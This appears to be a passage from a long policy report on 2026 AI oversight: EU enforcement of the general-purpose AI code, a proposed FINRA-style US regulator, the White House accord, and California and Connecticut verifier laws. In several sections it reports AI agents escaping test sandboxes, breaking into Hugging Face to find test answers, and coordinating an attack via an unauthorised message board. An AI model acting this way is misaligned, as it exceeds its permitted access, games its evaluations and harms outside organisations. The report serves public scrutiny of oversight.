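By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and must prove that it meets the transparency and copyright duties in some other way. Meta, the most prominent American company not on the list, announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

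Providers that refuse to sign the code still have all their legal duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they must demonstrate compliance by other means. They also do not get the extra trust the Commission promises signatories.

### What outsiders can see and contest

The code is free to read, unlike EN 18286, but the documents that companies produce under it are much harder to get. Signatories give the AI Office their risk frameworks and Model Reports unredacted, except where national security laws require redactions. They need only publish summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may omit sensitive commercial information from these summaries, along with anything that would weaken their safety measures. Incident reports go to the authorities, and Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect any confidential information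 they receive.

Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a full account of the virus test could help somebody make a virus. But the company is the first to judge whether the public needs a summary at all, and its reasons for accepting the risk may deserve public debate most.

An outsider who suspects a breach has few ways to report it. The AI Office opened a complaints tool in August 2026, but Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) notes that the tool does not cover model providers' duties under Articles 53 to 55. Companies that build products on somebody else's model can complain about those duties through a separate channel. Employees and contractors can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool, which the code's chairs had recommended when they finished their work. Anyone else can write to the AI Office but cannot file a formal complaint about those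 duties.

Challenging the code in court would be harder still. The Commission approved it through an opinion, and the EU treaties do not allow people to ask the EU courts to annul opinions. A claimant would have to persuade the judges that the approval was binding in substance and that it affected the claimant directly. Providers are in a much better position, because a provider fined by the Commission can challenge the fine at the Court of Justice and argue there about what the Act requires.

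Outsiders have some influence through the Act's Advisory Forum, which can advise the AI Office but not overrule it. In November 2026, the forum elected a co-chair from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil-liberties group. The AI Office briefed the forum on its enforcement work at the same meeting, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### Enforcement since August 2026

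The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, though providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the office can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

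The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office.

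By then two of the code's signatories had disclosed serious failures. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to look for the answers. Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* attributes those three cases to a misconfigured test environment that allowed internet access.

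Both companies voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office judged insufficient, according to Euronews reporting cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On October 9, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. On November 6, the Commission sent more specific questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

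The code gives a signatory five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had filed reports. But she told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The five-day deadline is of little use in such cases because it starts only when the company learns of its model's involvement.

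The Commission may also lack jurisdiction. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and several lawyers think this covers the summer's incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* conceded that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission could also cite Article 55, which, as KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* notes, covers risks from the development of these models as well as from their use. Signatories to the code go further and promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act, so if the lawyers are right, it may be unable to enforce that promise for a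 model still in testing.

The companies' latest replies arrived on November 24. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. As of early December 2026, the Commission had not fined any model provider or announced that one had breached the Act.

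It is unclear whether the AI Office could check the answers. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell warned that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results and computing use. The code's chairs raised a similar concern in July 2025, calling for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit. A Scientific Panel of outside experts also advises the office. Bengio, who helped write the code, is a member, according to Punto Informatico, so he now advises the office that enforces the rules behind it. He knows the text well, but he would be an awkward choice to judge whether the text itself was at fault.

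### A minimum or a ceiling

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety chapter in July 2025 as a "minimum standard of practice". It isn't a legal minimum, because nobody has to sign the code, but the Commission seems to be treating it as one. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reads the August requests as a sign that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in some other way. On that reading, Meta, which rejected the code, still has to meet its substance.

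In Lisbon, Virkkunen went further and said that the Act itself obliges providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not mention outsiders, and the Act's recitals allow for internal or external testing. The firm requirement to use independent evaluators comes from the code. If the Commission holds non-signatories to it, a rule that nine appointed experts wrote and Parliament never voted on will bind companies that never agreed to it. That may well be good for safety, since a company is a poor judge of its own safety tests, but a company that refused could reasonably argue that the Commission had rewritten the statute.

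There is less evidence on whether the code also limits how much companies do. Much of it requires methods that are at least "state of the art", so it should become stricter as testing improves, even if nobody amends the text. But a company that has satisfied the code has little legal reason to do more, and the Commission has not yet publicly ruled that a signatory's compliance fell short of the Act. Formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the code, could require it to decide. If either company can show that it followed every measure, the Commission will have to accept that as enough or explain what more the Act required.

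## A proposed industry-funded regulator modelled on FINRA

In the summer of 2026, several American AI executives and officials backed a regulator that the AI industry would pay for and a federal agency would supervise. Their model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit corporation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can expel them from the business. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members under the supervision of a government agency, in this case the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Thomas (2026) points out in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that Congress has used similar arrangements for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

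### Two plans, three days apart

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on July 14, 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposes a "Standards Body". The body's board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives, but he doesn't say how many seats they would get, who would appoint them, or whether the developers' staff could fill the rest. Most of the money would probably come from industry, because the body would need expensive engineers and a lot of computing power.

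The Standards Body would write the tests and run those involving national security with federal agencies and the national laboratories. It would also decide which models count as frontier models, using benchmarks it chose and regularly updated. At first, developers would voluntarily hand over their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. If the situation became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers.

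This would give one private body a lot of power. In the virus example, it would write the test, choose the failing score and eventually decide whether the company could release the model. Hassabis does not explain who would declare the tests reliable enough to become compulsory, or how a company could appeal. He wants federal oversight but names no supervising agency. He told Axios that he hoped the body would be working before the end of the year, according to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

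The second plan became public three days later, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop it, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. There is no published text, so outsiders know about the plan from unnamed people who spoke to the Bloomberg reporters Eastland and Cook for *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*.

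Bessent's plan names the SEC as the supervisor. It would also let Wall Street firms, which worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks, help AI companies set the safety standards. Hassabis mentions no role for the financial industry. Eastland and Cook could not establish which tests Bessent's plan would require, who would pay, or how much the SEC would do. Both plans followed improvised federal action, in which the government used export controls against Anthropic's models and pressed OpenAI to change a release.

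Microsoft's Satya Nadella, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all praised Hassabis's proposal. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) names Senator Dave McCormick as a supporter. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Hassabis, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei broadly agreed on outside testing before release, and on a body that could limit access to dangerous models. Google had already proposed a FINRA-style organisation in June. The companies' support is some evidence that the scheme is workable, but they also had an interest in replacing sudden government orders with rules they would help to write. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, was less keen, complaining that America was "tying itself in knots", partly through the push for government approval of models.

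### How FINRA makes a rule

Brokerages that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, so its rules are compulsory in practice. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to Thomas. The public governors may not have a material business relationship with a member firm, and they are not chosen by voters or the president.

Rule 4111 is an example of how the process works. FINRA wanted to make firms with unusually bad disciplinary records set aside money they could not withdraw without its consent. It asked for comments on the proposal in May 2019, although federal rulemaking law did not require it to. It filed the proposed rule with the SEC in November 2020, and the SEC published it in the Federal Register for public comment the following month. The SEC approved the rule in July 2021, and it took effect on January 1, 2022.

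The SEC must approve a FINRA rule proposal if it finds the proposal consistent with the securities laws. Anyone harmed by an approval order can ask a federal court to review it. The SEC can also add to or delete from FINRA's existing rules. Some rule changes, including many fee changes, take effect as soon as FINRA files them, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days.

FINRA is not a federal agency, so the Administrative Procedure Act and FOIA do not apply to it. SEC supervision restores some of the safeguards those laws provide. The SEC publishes FINRA's proposed rules for public comment and must justify approving them. But the public cannot demand the emails in which FINRA's staff settled the details. A FOIA request to the SEC covers only records that the SEC holds, and the usual exemptions apply.

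### How FINRA expels a firm

FINRA's enforcement staff bring a complaint before a hearing panel, usually a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The losing side can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council. After that, the firm can go to the SEC, which reviews the case afresh, and then to a federal appeals court.

FINRA's predecessor expelled PAZ Securities for failing to answer its requests for information, and the SEC upheld the penalty in 2005. PAZ appealed, and in 2007 an appeals court sent the case back because the SEC had not adequately explained why such a severe penalty served to protect investors. The SEC upheld the expulsion again with a fuller explanation, which the court accepted in 2009. PAZ lost, but its appeal forced a public agency to give proper reasons for a private body's decision.

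Only the firm has these rights. An investor who thinks FINRA let a broker off too lightly has no comparable appeal, and courts have generally protected FINRA from damages claims over its regulatory work. Unless Congress corrected the imbalance, an AI regulator modelled on FINRA would probably favour developers over outsiders in the same way. Ordinary agencies already favour the firms they regulate to some degree.

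Another weakness is that, under FINRA's rules, an appeal to the SEC automatically delays most penalties but not an expulsion. The SEC can grant a delay, but a firm that has to stop trading may go out of business before anyone in government has looked at the evidence. This problem led to the most important recent court case about FINRA's powers.

### The limits on private power

The private nondelegation doctrine holds that the government may not give a private body the final say over how other people must behave. It goes back to *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and their miners set hours and wages for the rest of the industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court accepted a revised scheme because the private coal boards only proposed prices, which a federal commission could approve,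 reject or change.

Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, invoked the doctrine against FINRA. In 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money, in part by charging a $5,000 monthly account fee, and ordered its expulsion. Alpine appealed within FINRA, which put the expulsion on hold, but the panel had also ordered the firm to stop the misconduct immediately. In 2023 FINRA's staff accused Alpine of violating that order tens of thousands of times and began an expedited case that could have led to its expulsion before any SEC review.

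Alpine sued, and in November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* that the firm would probably win its argument that an expulsion could not take effect before SEC review. FINRA could continue with its hearing, but it could not enforce an expedited expulsion until the SEC had reviewed it or the time for seeking review had run out. The ruling was preliminary, applied only to expedited expulsions, and did not declare FINRA unconstitutional. Judge Justin Walker would have stopped the hearing too, because he thought FINRA's officers were probably exercising government power without a proper appointment. In June 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

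That same month the Supreme Court decided *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which was more favourable to agencies that use private help. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes phone companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. A private company estimates how much the fund will need each quarter, which determines how much the phone companies pay. The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and has the final say on its estimates. The challengers complained that the FCC hardly ever used its power to change the estimates, but the majority was satisfied that the FCC had that power.

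The horse racing cases are closer to what Hassabis wants, since they concern a private body, supervised by the Federal Trade Commission, that writes safety rules and punishes people who break them. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the scheme down in 2022 because the commission could reject the body's rules but not rewrite them. Congress quickly gave the commission that power. In 2024 the same court accepted the rule-writing but ruled against the enforcement, because the private body could investigate and charge people without the commission's approval. The Eighth Circuit upheld both parts that year. The Supreme Court set aside both 2024 rulings in June 2025 and told the two courts to reconsider them in light of *Consumers' Research*, which left the question of enforcement open.

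Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) summarises a paper on this question by the law professor Kevin Frazier. He thinks existing government systems are unsuited to detecting the risks of frontier models, so he sees a need for some new body.

### What an AI version would need

Hassabis's voluntary stage raises few of these problems, because a company that declines a review breaks no law. The problems begin when companies are required to pass the review. Congress would then have to enact a statute that gives an agency enough power to review and reverse the body's decisions. The cases suggest three requirements for the virus test.

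- The agency approves the test and the failing score before they bind anyone, and can change them.
- The agency, not the private body, decides which companies and models the law covers. Thomas recommends this as well, because existing members would be tempted to draw the boundary in their own favour.
- A company can get the agency to review a failed test before the result does it irreparable damage.

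The first requirement fits badly with Hassabis's timetable. He suggests updating the tests perhaps every three months, whereas Rule 4111 spent about eight months at the SEC alone. The questions in a virus test must also stay secret, or companies could train their models to pass it. The agency could take public comments on the dangers the test should measure and on the failing score, and let the private body change the secret questions without another round of comments. The public would then have a say in the value judgement, which matters more than the wording of individual questions.

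The third raises a problem that did not arise in *Alpine*. If a company's appeal suspended a failed result, a dangerous model could be in use before the agency finished its review. It would be safer to keep the model off the market and have the agency decide within the 30-day review period. But to check every refusal in 30 days, the agency would need its own biologists and engineers, whom the government was supposed to avoid hiring by relying on the private body.

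The SEC has supervised private regulators for decades, but Thomas notes that it lacks the technical expertise and security-clearance arrangements to evaluate models for biological or cyber threats. He would instead build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office in the Commerce Department. After *Consumers' Research*, the SEC's formal power to overrule the private regulator might satisfy a court, but it would do little for the public if nobody at the SEC could tell whether a test for such threats was any good.

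Thomas's proposal is more detailed than either July plan. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. A candidate for the board would need a majority in both groups, and the supervisor could veto the choice. If the body failed to write a rule on time, the supervisor could write it instead. Staff would audit companies throughout a model's life, even if the developer used the model only internally. Companies that sell computing power would fund the body through a levy, so that no single developer could threaten to withhold its money. A single regulator with an assured income would also prevent developers from shopping around for the most lenient verifier, which is a danger when private verifiers compete.

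Thomas also argues that such a board would be more independent than any agency. Since *Slaughter*, the president can dismiss most regulators, but not the directors of a private non-profit, and Thomas would let only the board remove its own members. But courts accept private regulators as constitutional because a public agency can overrule them, and the president now controls that agency. A White House that wanted a favoured developer's model approved could not fire the board, but it could tell the agency to reverse the board's decision. Thomas would limit the agency's power to edit rules and require it to give reasons that a court could review, which would help. If Congress protected the board much further, though, a court might decide it was no longer subordinate enough to the agency. And if the courts adopted Judge Walker's view, the directors themselves might need a government appointment,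 which would end their insulation from the president.

A more basic objection, which Thomas partly concedes, is that Congress could give an ordinary agency the same advantages by letting it pay engineers $1 million a year, charge the industry fees and make rules faster. He replies that Congress never does this for public agencies but has repeatedly done it through self-regulatory organisations. That is a fair point about Congress's habits, but it means the case for a private body rests more on political convenience than on private regulators being better.

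Critics come from both left and right. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, allows self-regulatory organisations a narrow role but says they cannot replace public oversight. *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article, notes that the newspaper had called a year earlier for such organisations to be abolished because they were opaque and unaccountable. The article still supports one for AI because AI moves faster than federal rulemaking.

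### The White House accord

The administration has so far chosen something much weaker. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four commitments. Each company will:

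1. monitor its models during training and use, for instance for cyber and biological dangers, and make sure they do not break into other systems;
2. give an internal team the job of checking that those controls work;
3. hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them as well;
4. have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

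The second half of the first commitment looks like a response to the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The accord could bring improvements inside the companies, because a director who has read an auditor's warning will find it harder to claim ignorance later.

The accord offers very little public accountability, though. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It has no statutory basis, supervisor or penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it provides for neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. Each developer can therefore pick its own auditor and its own version of the virus test. The companies will meet to agree on standards among themselves, and the four commitments send the results to each developer's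 board, not to the public. In Bovens's terms, the forum is part of the actor. The Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken public promise as deceptive, but it would first have to find out that the company had broken it.

On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Its members include Bessent and Vice President JD Vance (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026), so its report is due around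 the beginning of February 2027.

Clayton supervised FINRA as SEC chair during Trump's first term, so he knows the model better than most officials, but he has given no public sign of wanting to copy it. The day after the signing, he said that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He also rejected a pause in development.

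In November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will be the department's main contact with Clayton's group. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists the task force's jobs, which include coordinating prosecutions and advising on legislation "without burdensome regulation" but do not include enforcing the accord.

The most concrete step came in early December, when the force met representatives of the AI companies. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies promised to have their internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the year. The board committees are to meet by January 31, 2027, to assess whether the companies are following the accord.

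Bessent's plan has not been published, and the body that Hassabis wanted by the end of 2026 does not exist. The accord does state that it "may make sense" to turn its commitments into law as the technology develops. Clayton's report will be the administration's next obvious chance to say whether it agrees.

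## State laws that recognise private verifiers in California and Connecticut

The companies that signed the White House accord promised to hire outside auditors, but the accord doesn't define who counts as one. In 2026 California and Connecticut passed laws that let a state agency recognise private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), as competent to assess how AI developers handle risk. The laws draw on two proposals for private oversight, though neither state has adopted either in full.

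### Regulatory markets and private governance

Hadfield and Clark first released their plan for "regulatory markets" in December 2019. It works like this:

1. The government sets an outcome. This can be a number, such as how often a bank's AI approves fraudulent payments, or a principle, such as hiring without unjustified harm to protected groups.
2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome.
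3. Companies have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one.
4. The government audits the private regulators and sets rules to keep them competing honestly.

Hadfield and Clark think AI regulation has two deficits. The technical deficit is that legislators and agencies cannot turn broad legal demands into engineering requirements fast enough. Governments have mostly asked standards bodies to do this instead, which creates a democratic deficit because private engineers end up making political choices. This didn't matter much when the private Franklin Institute developed safety standards for steam boilers in 1836, because everyone agreed that riverboat boilers should not explode. But people disagree about what makes a hiring tool fair. Hadfield and Clark don't think opening up the committees would solve the problem, because they believe private committees shouldn't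 make such choices at all.

A regulatory market is supposed to fix both deficits. Private regulators would compete for customers, giving them a reason to invest in better tests. A private bank regulator, for example, might build software to sample transactions automatically. The government would still make the political choice by setting the required outcome.

The democratic part of Hadfield and Clark's solution works only if the required outcome is definite, but they would accept a principle such as a "reasonably low" rate of accidents for self-driving cars. Private regulators could interpret that phrase differently, and the company could choose the interpretation it preferred.

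Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary version in which developers could opt in to oversight by a government-authorised private body. The body would check that the whole firm, not only its largest model, met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would be protected from tort liability (lawsuits over wrongful injury) when customers misused its models. In the virus example, the victims' families could sue the poisoner but not the certified company.

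The protection would have limits. Ball thinks a developer could and probably should be liable if its model escaped from a test and began defrauding people. A similar incident happened at Hugging Face a year later.

Like Hadfield and Clark, Ball expects competing private bodies to adapt faster than a government regulator. He has a weaker answer to the democratic deficit, which is that legislators would create the scheme and the government would authorise and oversee the private bodies. He also thinks the current system is worse, because judges and juries with no particular expertise would write the first real standards in whatever cases happened to reach them. Hadfield and Clark want the government to specify the goals, whereas Ball compares frontier AI governance to designing a constitution, which sets procedures without specifying a goal. Unless the government specifies goals, competition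 between certifiers cannot show how much danger the public is willing to accept.

### What the market would need

For either plan to work, the government must be able to tell a good verifier from a lax one. It can do this when the harm is frequent. If banks that use one private regulator approve twice as much fraud as the others, officials will see the difference in the figures. But an engineered epidemic may never happen, so a verifier with a useless virus test could go years without a recorded failure. Officials would have to judge the test itself, which raises the same problem of expertise as putting the SEC in charge of a private regulator.

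The market also needs enough buyers and sellers. Ball sees the small number of firms building frontier models as an advantage because it makes the industry easier to oversee. But it also means that losing one customer could ruin a verifier. And if only two verifiers could test for biological risks, the government would be reluctant to remove either.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically select and pay the verifiers, which gives verifiers a financial reason to be lenient. It proposes requiring developers to carry insurance instead, so that insurers have their own money at stake. Hadfield and Clark rely on the licence to keep verifiers honest, and Ball says his plan includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. For either plan to work, verifiers must worry more about losing the state's approval than about losing customers.

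Another problem with Ball's version is that the developers most in need of checking can stay out. Hadfield and Freedman argue in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that only a government can set a baseline that applies to everyone. Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that turned Ball's proposal into model legislation. Ball was a fellow there when he wrote the proposal.

### How SB 813 lost its shield

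Fathom backed California's SB 813, which began much closer to Ball's plan. The 2025 version would have shielded developers from tort liability if they met standards set by a private organisation that the state attorney general had accredited. A much-changed SB 813 became law without the shield, although AI Frontiers says the bill failed.

The summary at the top of GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) describes another version, which would have set up a California AI Standards and Safety Commission to designate IVOs, adopt regulations and charge fees to cover its costs. The text that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, contains neither the commission nor the shield. It gives the job to the Government Operations Agency, an existing part of the governor's administration. The state Senate had given the bill final approval by 37 votes to none.

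### What the signed law does

The agency has until January 1, 2028, to write the criteria for becoming an IVO. It must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, employs people with enough technical expertise and manages its conflicts of interest. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, for reasons such as false statements in an audit report or lapses in cybersecurity.

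California's law doesn't specify how safe a model has to be. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, so two IVOs could propose virus tests with different failing scores. If the agency found both applicants competent, a developer could hire either one. California has thus adopted the licensed verifiers from Hadfield and Clark's plan without the government-set outcome that was supposed to make them democratic.

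The developer could also hire nobody, because the law states that it does not require anyone to engage an IVO or undergo an audit. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is therefore misleading. California does require some audits under other laws. SB 1119, which Newsom signed the next day, requires independent child-safety audits for operators of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

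A developer that hires an IVO may pay it "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a pass, but the developer can still hire a different IVO the next year, which is the incentive problem raised in AI Frontiers. The IVO must also be independent of the company it assesses in its operations and management.

Outsiders have some influence over the criteria. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and must report the groups' findings to the Legislature. Consumer, labour and civil-society organisations have no guaranteed seat, but they are on a long list of people whom the agency should consult "as appropriate". California's administrative procedure law normally requires a public comment period before an agency adopts rules, and nothing in SB 813 exempts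 the agency from it. The agency must publish the finished criteria on its website, so they will be free to read, unlike EN 18286.

The public will learn much less about what IVOs find. Each IVO must send the agency and the Legislature an annual report, but the report is about the IVO itself, summarising its standards and methods and describing changes to its governance policies and relevant funding. The IVO may redact trade secrets and anything whose release would threaten cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain each redaction as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

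No provision of SB 813 requires an IVO to disclose which models it examined or what it concluded. The bill would not oblige an IVO to tell the state if it discovered that a model could help somebody make a virus. A resident who believed an IVO had approved a dangerous model would have no express right to see the assessment or appeal against it.

The only part of the shield that remains is a sentence about lawsuits over harm from AI systems. Under it, the fact that an audit was performed under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The sentence refers to performing the audit, not passing it. A company could cite the audit as evidence of care, while a victim could try to use it to show that the company knew about a flaw. A law firm writing on Mondaq considers the exact meaning unclear but suggests that courts may count an audit in the company's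 favour.

Dropping the shield was good for potential victims, who keep their right to sue, but it also removed the main reason for a developer to volunteer for verification. Hadfield and Freedman expect other incentives to help, because insurers could charge verified developers less and large customers could insist on verification. SB 813 doesn't require either.

### The auditor registry

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It places duties on auditors but, like SB 813, does not require developers to hire one. From January 1, 2029, only auditors registered with the Government Operations Agency may offer or conduct "covered" audits, which assess whether a company has the internal controls it needs to comply with state law.

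According to Mondaq, a registered auditor must follow these rules:

- It may not take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity.
- It may not evaluate its own earlier work, or assign a person who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the previous 12 months.
- Its report must describe the results, the audit's limitations, how to fix any deficiencies and whether the company followed its own safety standards.
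- It must keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

The agency can investigate alleged violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. These rules are firmer than those in SB 813, but they apply to audits of legal compliance. A laboratory that only ran a virus test might fall outside them unless state law required the test. Registration is also weak evidence of skill, because an auditor registers by supplying information about its services, certifications and procedures, whereas an IVO has to demonstrate expertise to the agency.

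The first of these rules will be awkward to apply, because a fee from the audited company is a financial interest, yet SB 813 expressly permits such fees. The agency will have to decide how much repeat business from a single developer is too much.

On September 18, California Governor Newsom ordered the agency to move faster. *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brings the deadline for the IVO criteria forward to May 1, 2027, and requires the agency to have the auditor registry under way by December 1, 2027. It also calls for recommendations on stronger measures, such as placing IVOs inside developers' offices and having them verify the safety documents that developers must file.

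### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut passed its scheme in the spring of 2026 as part of a wider AI law. AI Frontiers reports that the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs) in a multi-year pilot. Certification by an IVO would help a company in court but would not shield it completely.

Capping the number of verifiers at five should make them easier to supervise, and a pilot gives legislators a natural point to change or end the scheme. But the cap also limits the competition that both theories depend on, and could leave only one or two verifiers able to assess any particular danger.

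Virginia has told a state commission to study private verification. Hadfield and Freedman write that a bill in Ohio would give a verified developer a rebuttable presumption that it had taken reasonable care, so a victim would have to prove otherwise. That benefit is stronger than what California offers but weaker than the shield in the 2025 version of SB 813. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire federally licensed IVOs.

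### How a verifier can depend on the company it examines

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows why independence takes more than a rule about fees. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examined how OpenAI's agents had behaved. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

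Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, put the cost of the AI use in that investigation at $400,000. METR didn't pay this because OpenAI gave it free credits to use its models. According to a summary of the article from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, the investigators used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A related model could share the blind spots of the agents under investigation, though this does not mean that it misled the investigators.

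METR discloses in its *Featured Research* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and free credits to use them. Such credits are worth large sums for a non-profit. METR (2026) valued another set, which an intruder had stolen and used, at about $600,000.

METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions of the Hugging Face report. The published findings are unflattering to OpenAI, describing how its agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack over several days. The analysis by METR and Redwood is 91 pages long, more than twice the length of OpenAI's own technical report, according to the page counts in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

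There is no evidence here that OpenAI bought a favourable report. The weakness is that OpenAI could have refused to let the investigators in, given them fewer credits or declined to work with METR again, and METR would have had no legal way to object. METR staff member Rif Saurous acknowledged at a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

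SB 813 does little about this kind of dependence. Its payment rule concerns fees, and METR charges none. The ban on operational dependence might cover free credits and model access, but an agency that read it that strictly could disqualify almost anyone who wants to test an unreleased model, because only the developer can provide one. The law gives IVOs no right to demand access. A better rule would require developers to provide access and credits, so that an IVO could criticise a company without risking its ability to finish its work.

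### The November recommendations

Advisers to California's governor released a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 16. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the report recommends requiring major developers to meet state standards for safety, security and transparency. Licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) would turn the standards into testing procedures, get sufficient access to the models and give state regulators their unredacted findings. The state could also order an emergency shutdown, which a developer could challenge in court.

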